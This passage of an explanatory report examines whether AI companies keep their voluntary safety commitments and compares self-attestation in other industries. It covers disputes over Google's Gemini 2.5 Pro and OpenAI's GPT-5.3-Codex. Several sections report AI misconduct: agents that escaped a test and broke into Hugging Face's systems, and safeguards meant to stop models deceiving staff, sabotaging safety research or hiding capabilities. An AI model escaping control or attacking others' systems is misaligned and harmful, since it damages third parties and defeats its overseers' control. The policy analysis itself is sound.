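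The value of a fixed claim depends on its wording, because a vague statement gives a future whistleblower or court nothing definite to contradict. A specific claim can also become stronger evidence over time. If a false statement has a 10% chance of exposure each year, it has a 73% chance of surviving three years, while a true statement should always survive. A reader who was initially 52% confident that the statement was true should therefore be about 60% confident after three years without exposure. The gain is modest, and it disappears if nobody could have exposed a false statement.

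The argument from internal checks is the most persuasive, because it doesn't require outsiders to believe the statement. If ten of the 50 non-compliant companies in the 100-company example discover their breaches while preparing to attest, and correct them before signing, 60 companies will comply. At the original attestation rates, an outsider who sees an attestation should then be 62% confident that it is true, up from 52%. The likelihood ratio is still 1.09, so the attestation is no stronger as evidence. Confidence rises because more of the companies that attest are complying.

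Whether a company discovers a broken promise this way depends on how it prepares its statement. A company that copies last year's text will find nothing, and one that broke its promise knowingly is already aware of it. Larkfield could get the same benefit from an unpublished internal review, but without a signature due in December, its staff could postpone the review much more easily.

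## Have AI companies kept the commitments they signed?

There are no real figures for the 100-company example, because nobody has inspected enough AI companies to count how many of those that claim to comply really do. But the companies' record does show which promises left public evidence, and how two companies responded when critics accused them of breaking a promise.

### The White House commitments at the end of 2024

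Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using evidence up to 31 December 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%.

A zero means only that the study found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so its significance depends on the commitment. The signatories scored lowest on protecting model weights. The study's summary reports an average of 17% and eleven zeros, while its detailed table shows 23% and ten zeros because Palantir has full marks there but a zero in the summary. Either way, the low scores are weak evidence of a breach, since a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it.

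A zero on public reporting is more serious because the companies had promised to report publicly. All 16 described what their main model could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations. This doesn't prove that the other eleven broke their word, as some of their models may have fallen outside the commitments' scope. But the contrast fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the market already rewards companies for describing capabilities.

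The scoring was generous in places. Eight of the companies made no audio or image models but still got all four points for watermarking such content, which added 13 percentage points to each of their totals. The scoring also took a good deal of judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the scores, but two people who each say yes half the time would agree on 50% of yes-or-no questions by chance.

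Eight signatories had published some account of how they were meeting the commitments. They scored about 67% on average in the study, and the other eight scored about 40%. This comparison makes self-attestation look better than it should, because the scores give credit for publishing and the eight that published include the largest developers.

Wang and colleagues also disagreed with some of the companies' claims. Meta said it had kept its commitment to share information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models, but the scorers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but didn't specify that they covered its AI systems. Both companies had done something real, but it was somewhat different from what they had promised.

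There is no official monitoring of the commitments, so there is no government score to compare with these. Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise with later evidence. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, graded eight companies in its December 2025 index and gave few grades above a C. The index covers broader categories, such as safety frameworks and risk assessment, so it can't show whether the signatories had become better at keeping their 2023 promises.

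### Who met the Seoul deadline

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, before the Seoul summit, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Outsiders could more easily check the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, found just after the deadline that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six of them an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B−. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025),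 divides the Midas Project's results into six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short.

Four more companies had signed by the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what all 20 had published by December 2025.

| Published by December 2025 | Original 16 signatories | Later signatories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
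| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In an earlier version of the list, METR marked NVIDIA as missing and xAI's framework as a draft, so NVIDIA was late and xAI probably met the deadline with an unfinished one. Zhu's study of silent revisions, which includes versions from July 2026, also covers twelve developers, so the total does not seem to have grown that year.

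Besides publishing a framework, each company must set out what it will do if a model reaches its risk thresholds, according to AGORA's copy of the text. It must not develop or deploy the model at all if it can't keep the risk below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Only six have both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have since loosened theirs.

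By the end of 2025, perhaps six of the 20 signatories had a framework that contained what they had promised. That count covers only what the companies wrote. It is harder to establish whether they followed it, partly because, as Stelling and colleagues found, much of the wording is too vague for anyone to identify a breach.

### Google and the missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival systems by "meaningful margins" on industry benchmarks. It did not publish a report on the model's safety tests that day. Sixty UK parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Most of the dates come from TIME.

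- 3 April: Google's head of product for Gemini explained that there was no safety report because the release was "experimental", and added that Google had already run safety tests. Days earlier, the company had opened the model to all its free users.
- 9 April: Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not addressed questions about whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model.
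- 16 April: Google published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests, with a brief section on safety.
- 28 April: Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.
- 29 August: The campaign group PauseAI UK published the parliamentarians' letter. Google told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, had received the model, along with testers such as Apollo Research, but that AISI received it only after the release.

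PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) relies mainly on paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, under which companies explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models. It also cites the promises to assess risks before deployment and to be publicly transparent. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

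The wording of the Seoul commitments gives Google a reasonable defence. Paragraph VIII sets no deadline and does not require a company to name its testers, and another paragraph calls for companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The letter is also slightly unfair to Google. It mentions only a "minimal" model card a month after release, but Google had published 17 pages of results by 28 April.

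Google's argument that the release was experimental is much weaker. The Seoul text does not define deployment, but the parliamentarians are right that making a model available to hundreds of millions of people is deployment in any ordinary sense. Google had also promised the White House that it would publish safety evaluations for significant new models. Its users waited 22 days for any report and 34 days for detailed results.

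Google's reply to the letter also shows how a compliance statement can mislead without being false. The spokesperson said that "our models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", and described these checks as part of the development process. Most readers would conclude that AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its public release. But the reply left out when the testing took place, which TIME's readers learned because a journalist asked. Larkfield's statement that it had tested every model it released left out the same information.

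The dispute does not appear to have ended in a ruling, because no authority was responsible for deciding whether a signatory had kept the Seoul commitments. The parliamentarians asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say who tested each model and when. Google does not seem to have agreed to any of this in its public replies. The UK's technology secretary had promised during the 2024 election campaign to "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but the government then delayed its plans for a law.

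Other companies had similar gaps in their reporting. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, notes that OpenAI decided not to publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". That argument has more support in the Seoul text, which covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and OpenAI's own reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and still had no safety report for it when the parliamentarians' letter came out.

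### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The second dispute concerned OpenAI's own framework. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report that this was the first launch it had treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the level at which its framework requires extra safeguards. It chose that level as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

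The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without some of those safeguards, which were meant to stop a model from acting against its developer, for example by deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so breaking a promise of this kind could also break the law.

OpenAI denied both. The company conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It had tried to clarify in the safety report that these safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI concluded from its own experts' judgement and the tests it used that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown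 such autonomy.

OpenAI therefore had to be right about both the wording and the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The passages METR quotes from the framework require "robust and effective safeguards" before releasing any High-level model, and they do not mention autonomy. But they don't specify which safeguards, so they don't settle the matter.

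OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure a model's long-range autonomy and used tests it believed were reasonable stand-ins. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is relevant but not conclusive, because a model can be more autonomous than its rivals and still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind, which its explanation did not quantify.

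The criticism of OpenAI's timing is harder to answer. OpenAI explained the narrower reading in the report on the model that needed it, and a company inventing an exception would have said much the same thing at the same time. The explanation is therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI originally meant. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending the framework before the launch, as the Midas Project argued it should have.

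The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it appears to have published no findings as of early December 2026. OpenAI still says it complied.

Google and OpenAI each responded to a specific accusation with a general statement of compliance, relying on their own reading of a disputed term. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they fit the assumption that companies will usually claim to comply whether or not they do. Because the commitments were specific and the documents were dated, outsiders could at least work out what the disagreement was about. They couldn't have done that if Google had promised only to be responsible.

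### Did the 2026 incidents break any commitments?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic's models have also been involved in safety incidents. In November, according to Uuk, the European Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and how they had since changed their security and safety practices.

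Some of OpenAI's commitments never covered an event like the July incident, so the incident does not prove that its earlier assurances were worthless.

In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to search for dangerous capabilities before major public releases and to protect model weights from theft or unsanctioned release. Neither promise covers an unreleased model that attacks someone else's computers during a test, so officials could not have relied on OpenAI's commitments to prevent such an attack.

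The Seoul commitments are broader, covering development as well as deployment. Companies promised to assess risks "as appropriate" before and during training, and to continue developing a model only if the remaining risk stayed below their thresholds. Whether OpenAI broke that promise depends on where it had set its thresholds.

Those thresholds are in OpenAI's own framework, which comes closest to covering the incident. According to the passages METR quotes, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The level applies to capabilities that create a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm "with no ready precedent".

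Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model in the July incident appeared to meet the Critical criteria for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, agreed, based on "a plain reading" of the framework. If they are right, the commitment applied to this model. But a critic would still have to show that OpenAI knew or should have known this before the incident, and that its safeguards fell short of the required standard. The escape is strong evidence that the safeguards fell short, but OpenAI might fairly reply that it learned what the model could do from the incident itself.

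That reply works only for the period before the attack. Once a company has seen what its model can do, it can't claim it didn't know, and OpenAI's framework would require the stronger safeguards for continued development of a Critical model. Calvin asked OpenAI, through Fortune, whether it disputed the Critical label and whether it would have suitable safeguards before going further. OpenAI's actions after July matter more for judging its compliance than the incident alone.

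The incident also bears on OpenAI's defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. In February the company justified leaving out certain safeguards by saying that the model lacked long-range autonomy. In July, according to Johnston, the system operated independently over the course of a week. The July agents apparently ran on a different model, so the February statement may have been true. But if read as an assurance about OpenAI's systems in general, it was badly out of date within six months.

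A developer has to let a model try hacking to find out whether it is good at it, and the July attack began during such a test. Even on the day the test harmed another company, OpenAI could have truthfully attested that it was testing its models for dangerous cyber capabilities. The Seoul text has many clauses on assessing models but none on isolating them during the assessment. A future version could fairly easily add one.

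The incidents have also increased calls for outside checks. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other organisations point out that the most demanding duties under the AI Act depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including those about evaluation results.

### Does signing change what companies do?

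Companies that signed might behave better because they signed, or they might have signed because they were already doing most of what the text required. The second explanation alone can account for a large gap between signatories and other companies.

Suppose there are ten large developers and ten small ones. Each large developer has a 90% chance of publishing its safety tests and each small one has a 40% chance, whether or not it signs a code. If eight large developers and two small ones sign, the expected share that publish is 80% among the signatories and 50% among the rest. An observer who ignored size would wrongly attribute the difference of 30 percentage points to the code.

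Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments. All 16 had signed, and the study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can only compare signatories with each other. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

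Six of the seven July signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, and they have the six highest scores in the study. The seventh, Inflection, is a much smaller company that signed on the same day and scored 37%, below the September average. One company's score isn't conclusive, but it suggests that signing early mattered less than being a large developer with staff to write safety reports.

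The best evidence that signing changed what companies did comes from the Seoul deadline. A few companies had been publishing frameworks since September 2023, before they were asked to in Seoul. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, apparently covered three frameworks, though a few others may have existed by then. Soon after the deadline, METR's list had eleven frameworks. All twelve developers now on it are signatories. A fixed date, a specific document and a public list of who had produced it probably led some companies to write a framework sooner than they otherwise would have.

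Competitors' examples and the prospect of new laws may also have led companies to write safety frameworks. Nine of the 20 signatories missed the deadline or never published a full framework, with no obvious consequences. Writing a framework is also much easier than delaying a launch, and there is no comparable evidence that signing led any company to run a test it would have skipped or hold back a model it would have released. Such evidence would have to come from dated internal records, ideally from similar companies, some that signed and some that did not.

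Companies could supply part of this evidence themselves. Wang and colleagues proposed their six-month report partly to clarify whether signatories did anything they would not have done without signing. They also praise a page where Anthropic lists its commitments alongside the actions it believes fulfil them. If every company published such a page and added the date each practice began, readers could at least rule out practices that began before the company signed.

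## How has self-attestation worked in other industries?

Testing whether signing a code changes conduct requires a measure of conduct that covers both signatories and other companies, preferably starting before the code existed. Nobody has such a measure for AI developers, but there is one for US chemical plants, which have reported their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year since 1987.

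### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The main US trade association for chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the conduct of careless ones.

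Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association, but no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in theory revoke a company's membership, but by 2000 it had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

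The codes also set no targets. The code on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not say by how much. A company could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices, and its chief executive could truthfully sign the form either way.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with non-members, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies.

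1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest.
2. They estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would be expected to emit each year.
3. They recorded how far each plant was above or below that figure, and averaged the results for each company.
4. They compared how members' and non-members' results changed from year to year.

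The second step matters because a plant can pollute less every year and still fall behind similar plants. Suppose a plant is expected to emit 100 units and emits 120. A year later, similar plants have improved, so it is expected to emit 90, and it emits 115. Its emissions have fallen by five units, but it has gone from 20 units above the expected level to 25 above.

Toxicity-weighted emissions in the chemical industry fell by nearly 50% over the period King and Lenox studied, so many members of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, could truthfully report large cuts. But King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to what their size and branch of the industry would predict. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, yet members improved no faster than they had before the programme began. This may be because membership gave companies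 some protection from campaigners, who then turned their attention to non-members.

The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest. They also polluted more than similar companies did, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's reputation. A customer who took membership as a sign of a cleaner company would have been wrong on average.

The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

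#### A second look at emissions

As with the AI codes, companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, which can make the programme look better or worse than it is.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this problem by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, including its plant in Louisiana. But that pressure does not directly reduce pollution in Louisiana. Any change in Louisiana that goes with Dow's greater likelihood of joining can therefore be credited to the programme.

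"Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution? Responsible Care in the chemical industry" (2013) studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership in Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary environmental and safety program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset about three and a half years of progress.

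This method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't make it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since only some calculations in the earlier draft, which had a smaller sample, showed an increase. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

#### Fewer accidents

The same two researchers found a much better result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They examined 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones owned by non-members, put the fall at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

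One programme, with the same chief executives signing the same yearly form, therefore seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. The most likely reason is that accidents are very expensive for the company. They can injure staff, destroy equipment and stop production, so the company has good reason to use what it learns from other members about preventing them. Routine pollution mostly harms other people. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits economic theory, which predicts that unchecked statements are more reliable when the speaker's interests match the listener's.

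### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the chemical industry was promising more outside checks. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's criticism of Responsible Care and a reply from Terry Yosie of the chemical association. Yosie said that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included verification by outsiders. From 2005, an outside auditor had to certify members' management systems.

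Looking back on the reforms in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise.

Later studies give less reason for optimism. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that mandatory certification had no discernible average effect on members' emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but they probably would have detected a large one.

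The auditors' task may explain this. The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, says that auditors visit headquarters and facilities to confirm that a company has a management system for continual improvement. Companies must renew the certificate every three years. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for setting pollution targets even if the targets are unambitious. Certification made the companies' statements about their procedures more believable, but the neighbours of a chemical plant wanted to know how much it emitted.

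### Yearly self-certification for data transfers

Regular renewal has a longer record in privacy law. EU law restricts the export of personal data to countries without adequate protection. In 2000 the EU and the United States agreed on a scheme called Safe Harbor, which let an American company receive such data if it certified to the US Department of Commerce every year that it followed a set of privacy principles. The department published a list of certified companies, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against those that deceived the public.

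The list was public, so outsiders could compare it with the claims on companies' websites. Galexia, an Australian consultancy, did this in 2008 and found more than 200 organisations that claimed to have certified but were not members.

The FTC brought its first cases over such claims in October 2009, against six companies. All six had once been members in good standing, according to Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified*. Each had let its certification lapse while its privacy policy or other materials still described it as current. They could have avoided the problem by renewing or editing the text. The settlements prohibited further false claims but imposed no fines.

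Even if the 2008 count included all six companies, the FTC had acted against at most 3% of the organisations counted. After the settlements, Galexia reported more than 300 organisations making false claims. A company that read about the six cases could reasonably conclude that the FTC was unlikely to act against it, and that the consequences would be minor if it did.

Many of these false claims were probably oversights, in which a company missed its renewal date and forgot to remove "we are certified under Safe Harbor" from its website. Including an expiry date in the attestation would have reduced this problem, because readers could have seen that it was out of date without consulting the list.

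A claim of membership based on a lapsed certificate is also the easiest kind of false statement to find. The lapse does not show whether the company protected people's data, and a company with a current certificate might have protected it badly. Galexia found that hundreds of members' privacy policies did not name the body that would handle complaints, although the scheme required it. Other members used complaint bodies that charged thousands of dollars to open a case. By early 2016 the FTC had brought 39 Safe Harbor cases, nearly all about false claims of membership. Three, against Google, Facebook and Myspace, alleged that the companies had broken the scheme's privacy principles.

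The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020, both times mainly over US intelligence agencies' access to the data. The current scheme, the Data Privacy Framework, began in July 2023 and still relies on yearly self-certification. Privacy Shield and the Data Privacy Framework gave the Department of Commerce a larger role in looking for false claims and removing companies that fail to renew. This makes the list of certified companies more accurate, but the companies on it are still mostly vouching for themselves.

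### Cybersecurity scores from defence contractors

The US defence department relied on contractors' own statements about their cybersecurity for several years before deciding that these were not enough. Contractors that handled sensitive but unclassified information had until the end of 2017 to meet a federal standard with 110 security requirements. In 2019 the department's inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently meet the standard.

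From late 2020, contractors had to score themselves against the standard and file the result with the government. The scale runs from −203 to 110, where 110 means a company meets every requirement. A basic self-assessment could be up to three years old.

The US Justice Department's settlement with MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, shows how inaccurate a self-reported cybersecurity score can be. The company reported a score of 104 in January 2021, but a consultant it had hired put the figure at −142 in July 2022. The company did not correct its official score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle this and other allegations about its cybersecurity.

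A precise number is easier to disprove than a vague assurance, but one case that ended in a settlement shows that it is not necessarily more reliable. One such case is not enough to estimate how many other scores were wrong.

The department's new programme, Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), combines self-attestation with outside checks according to how sensitive the information is.

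| Level | Assessment | Interval | Affirmation by a senior official |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | By the company | Every year | Every year |
| 2 | By the company or an accredited outside assessor, depending on the contract | Every three years | Every year |
| 3 | By the government, after an outside assessment at level 2 | Every three years | Every year |

The yearly affirmation covers the gap between outside assessments. An assessor might approve a company in 2026 and not return until 2029. In 2027 and 2028, a senior company official must still affirm that the company meets the requirements. The government relies on the company's word in those years, but it has a recent outside result to compare it with.

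A false affirmation can also be expensive. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so signing without looking at the records is not necessarily a defense. Employees have a strong reason to report a false statement, because someone who reports the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and receive part of the proceeds. In the MORSECORP case, the whistleblower received $851,000.

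The defence department began adding CMMC requirements to contracts on 10 November 2025, mostly for self-assessments. The second phase, scheduled to start on 10 November 2026, makes outside certification at level 2 a regular condition of relevant contracts. Full use is planned from November 2028. It is too early to know whether the programme has improved security. The department can refuse to give a company a contract, but no sponsor of a voluntary AI code has that power over a signatory that sells mainly to the public.

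### When inspectors are nearby

Since the 1990s, the EPA has encouraged companies to look for their own violations of environmental law, and it reduces the penalties for those that disclose and correct them. Participating companies also commit to keep policing themselves. This commitment has no fixed renewal date, but government inspectors continue to visit, so researchers can study how the companies behaved afterwards.

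Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined which US industrial facilities improved their compliance after committing to regulate themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act.

Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Companies that volunteer are more likely to mean it than those that commit only to escape a particular penalty, which have got what they wanted once the threat is gone. Regular inspections still help volunteers keep their promises, partly because inspections can lead to sanctions, which gives managers a reason to keep spending money after the first enthusiasm has passed.

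Short and Toffel found that facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, in strategy+business, reports a similar conclusion from their earlier working paper, that self-policing can help companies with good records but is unlikely to improve those with a history of violations. Self-attestation therefore works least well when a regulator uses it to reform its worst companies. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

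Neither inspections nor company commitments happen at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of facility involved. The finding about poor compliers is still useful, because anyone deciding how far to trust a new commitment can look up the company's record.

### Does signing change the signer?

A signature might also improve conduct by making the signer feel more bound to tell the truth, but the best-known evidence for this turned out to be unreliable. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four co-authors reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed before giving any information instead of afterward. In 2020 the same five researchers and two others published six new experiments in which moving the signature made no difference. The next year, a post on the blog *Data Colada* showed that the data in one of the original studies, on car insurance, had very probably been fabricated.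 The journal then retracted the 2012 paper.

Explicit oaths have done better. In a *Nature Human Behaviour* study, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths with 21,506 participants in the UK and the United States. Participants earned money in a game, then declared their income for tax, and could keep more by lying. Ten of the oaths significantly increased compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective one nearly halved tax evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect, so what people swore to evidently mattered.

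The result is a poor guide to how companies would behave, because in the experiment the same person took the oath, knew the true figure, wrote the declaration and kept the money. At a company such as Larkfield, these are usually different people, and an oath by the head of safety has no effect on an engineer who never sees the form.

The experiment also tested a single oath, taken minutes before the decision, so it reveals little about one that an officer repeats every year.

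### What the programmes that worked had in common

| Case | What companies attest to | Renewal | Who checks | What outsiders measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Care before certification | Progress on management practices | Every year | Nobody outside the industry | Emissions and accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | A working management system | Every three years | Outside auditors | Emissions and accidents |
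| Safe Harbor | Compliance with privacy principles | Every year | The FTC, in a small number of cases | Whether companies claiming membership were members |
| CMMC | Compliance with security requirements | Every year, with a new assessment every three years at the higher levels | The company, an outside assessor or the government | Scores against 110 requirements |
| Environmental self-policing | Finding and correcting their own violations | No fixed date | Government inspectors | Later compliance with the Clean Air Act |

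Results were better where companies had their own reasons to keep the promise, as with preventing accidents, or where inspectors were likely to visit regardless of what the company reported. Frequent renewal did not make the difference. Chief executives signed their Responsible Care forms every year while their companies fell behind on pollution, and companies kept claiming Safe Harbor certification for years after it lapsed.

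The article from the Tuck School of Business lists three features of effective industry programmes: pressure from a government or campaign groups, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for changing the rules. The results of certification in the chemical industry suggest that impartial checks help the public only if they cover something the public cares about.

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. King and Lenox discuss the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that an earlier researcher, Joseph Rees, had credited with greatly reducing the risk of accidents at US nuclear plants. The institute had few members, government regulation limited competition between them, and it had the backing of a powerful regulator. It twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Members knew that an unfavourable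 assessment by their peers could have consequences that the institute could not impose itself.

### How well does the comparison carry over to AI?

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by the February 2025 deadline, whereas Responsible Care had 130 chemical producers as members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Companies in a small group can more easily notice when one of them breaks a promise. One or two large companies may also value the industry's reputation enough to pay for more than their share of the work.

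But AI companies compete much harder than regulated power companies did, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally partly for that reason. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers, so each company can leave the effort to the others. An accident at one AI developer might well damage the reputation of all of them, as the Bhopal disaster did in the chemical industry. They therefore share an interest in preventing accidents, but a developer that skips a test keeps the whole advantage of launching early.

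Like the chemical companies that joined Responsible Care, the first companies to sign the White House AI commitments were mostly large and well known, so signing may be only weak evidence that they were more careful than other developers.

AI also changes too quickly for this kind of evidence to arrive in time. A chemical plant might use the same process for decades, so a three-year-old certificate may still describe it fairly well, but an AI developer may have replaced its models several times in that period. The studies of certification in the chemical industry appeared 13 and 14 years after the rule they examined. The EU Code was published in 2025, so an equally slow evaluation of it would appear in 2038 or 2039.

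The small number of companies makes a code's effect even harder to measure. Suppose ten developers have signed a code and ten have not. Each non-signatory has a 30% chance of a serious incident in a given year, and signing halves that chance to 15%. In about 29% of years, at least as many signatories as non-signatories would still have a serious incident. An observer who looked only at one of those years would conclude that the code had no effect. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran could detect a fall in accidents partly because they had 14 years of data on nearly 3,000 plants.

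AI risk also has no agreed unit of measurement comparable to a pound of toxic emissions. Researchers can weight a plant's releases by toxicity, add them up and compare the total with that of similar plants. They cannot yet do this for AI models, because developers use different tests and thresholds, and the same model may behave differently with different tools. A developer can truthfully report that its latest model did better on its own safety tests, but that doesn't let anyone compare the model with a rival's.

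Incident reports could fill part of this gap if all developers had to file them under the same definitions, whether or not they had signed a code. Even then, a company that looked harder for incidents would report more of them. King and Lenox faced this problem because the chemical companies reported their own emissions. A count of AI incidents would be fairer if each developer also had to disclose how much it monitors its models, so that readers did not mistake closer monitoring for greater danger.

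## What does an independent audit add, and when does it fail?

Whether an audit adds anything to a company's own word depends on what the auditor examines, and on who chooses and pays the auditor. Outside certification did little for people living near US chemical plants, because the auditors confirmed that each company had a management system but did not judge how much its plants emitted. In the same way, an AI company could pass an audit that leaves out what the public most wants to know.

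### What an auditor needs

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer that promised to test each new model before release, hires an auditor. The auditor needs more than the signature that was enough for Larkfield's own compliance statement.

- A stated standard. Larkfield and the auditor have to settle in advance what counts as a test, a new model and a release. Otherwise Larkfield can dispute any bad finding by redefining a word.
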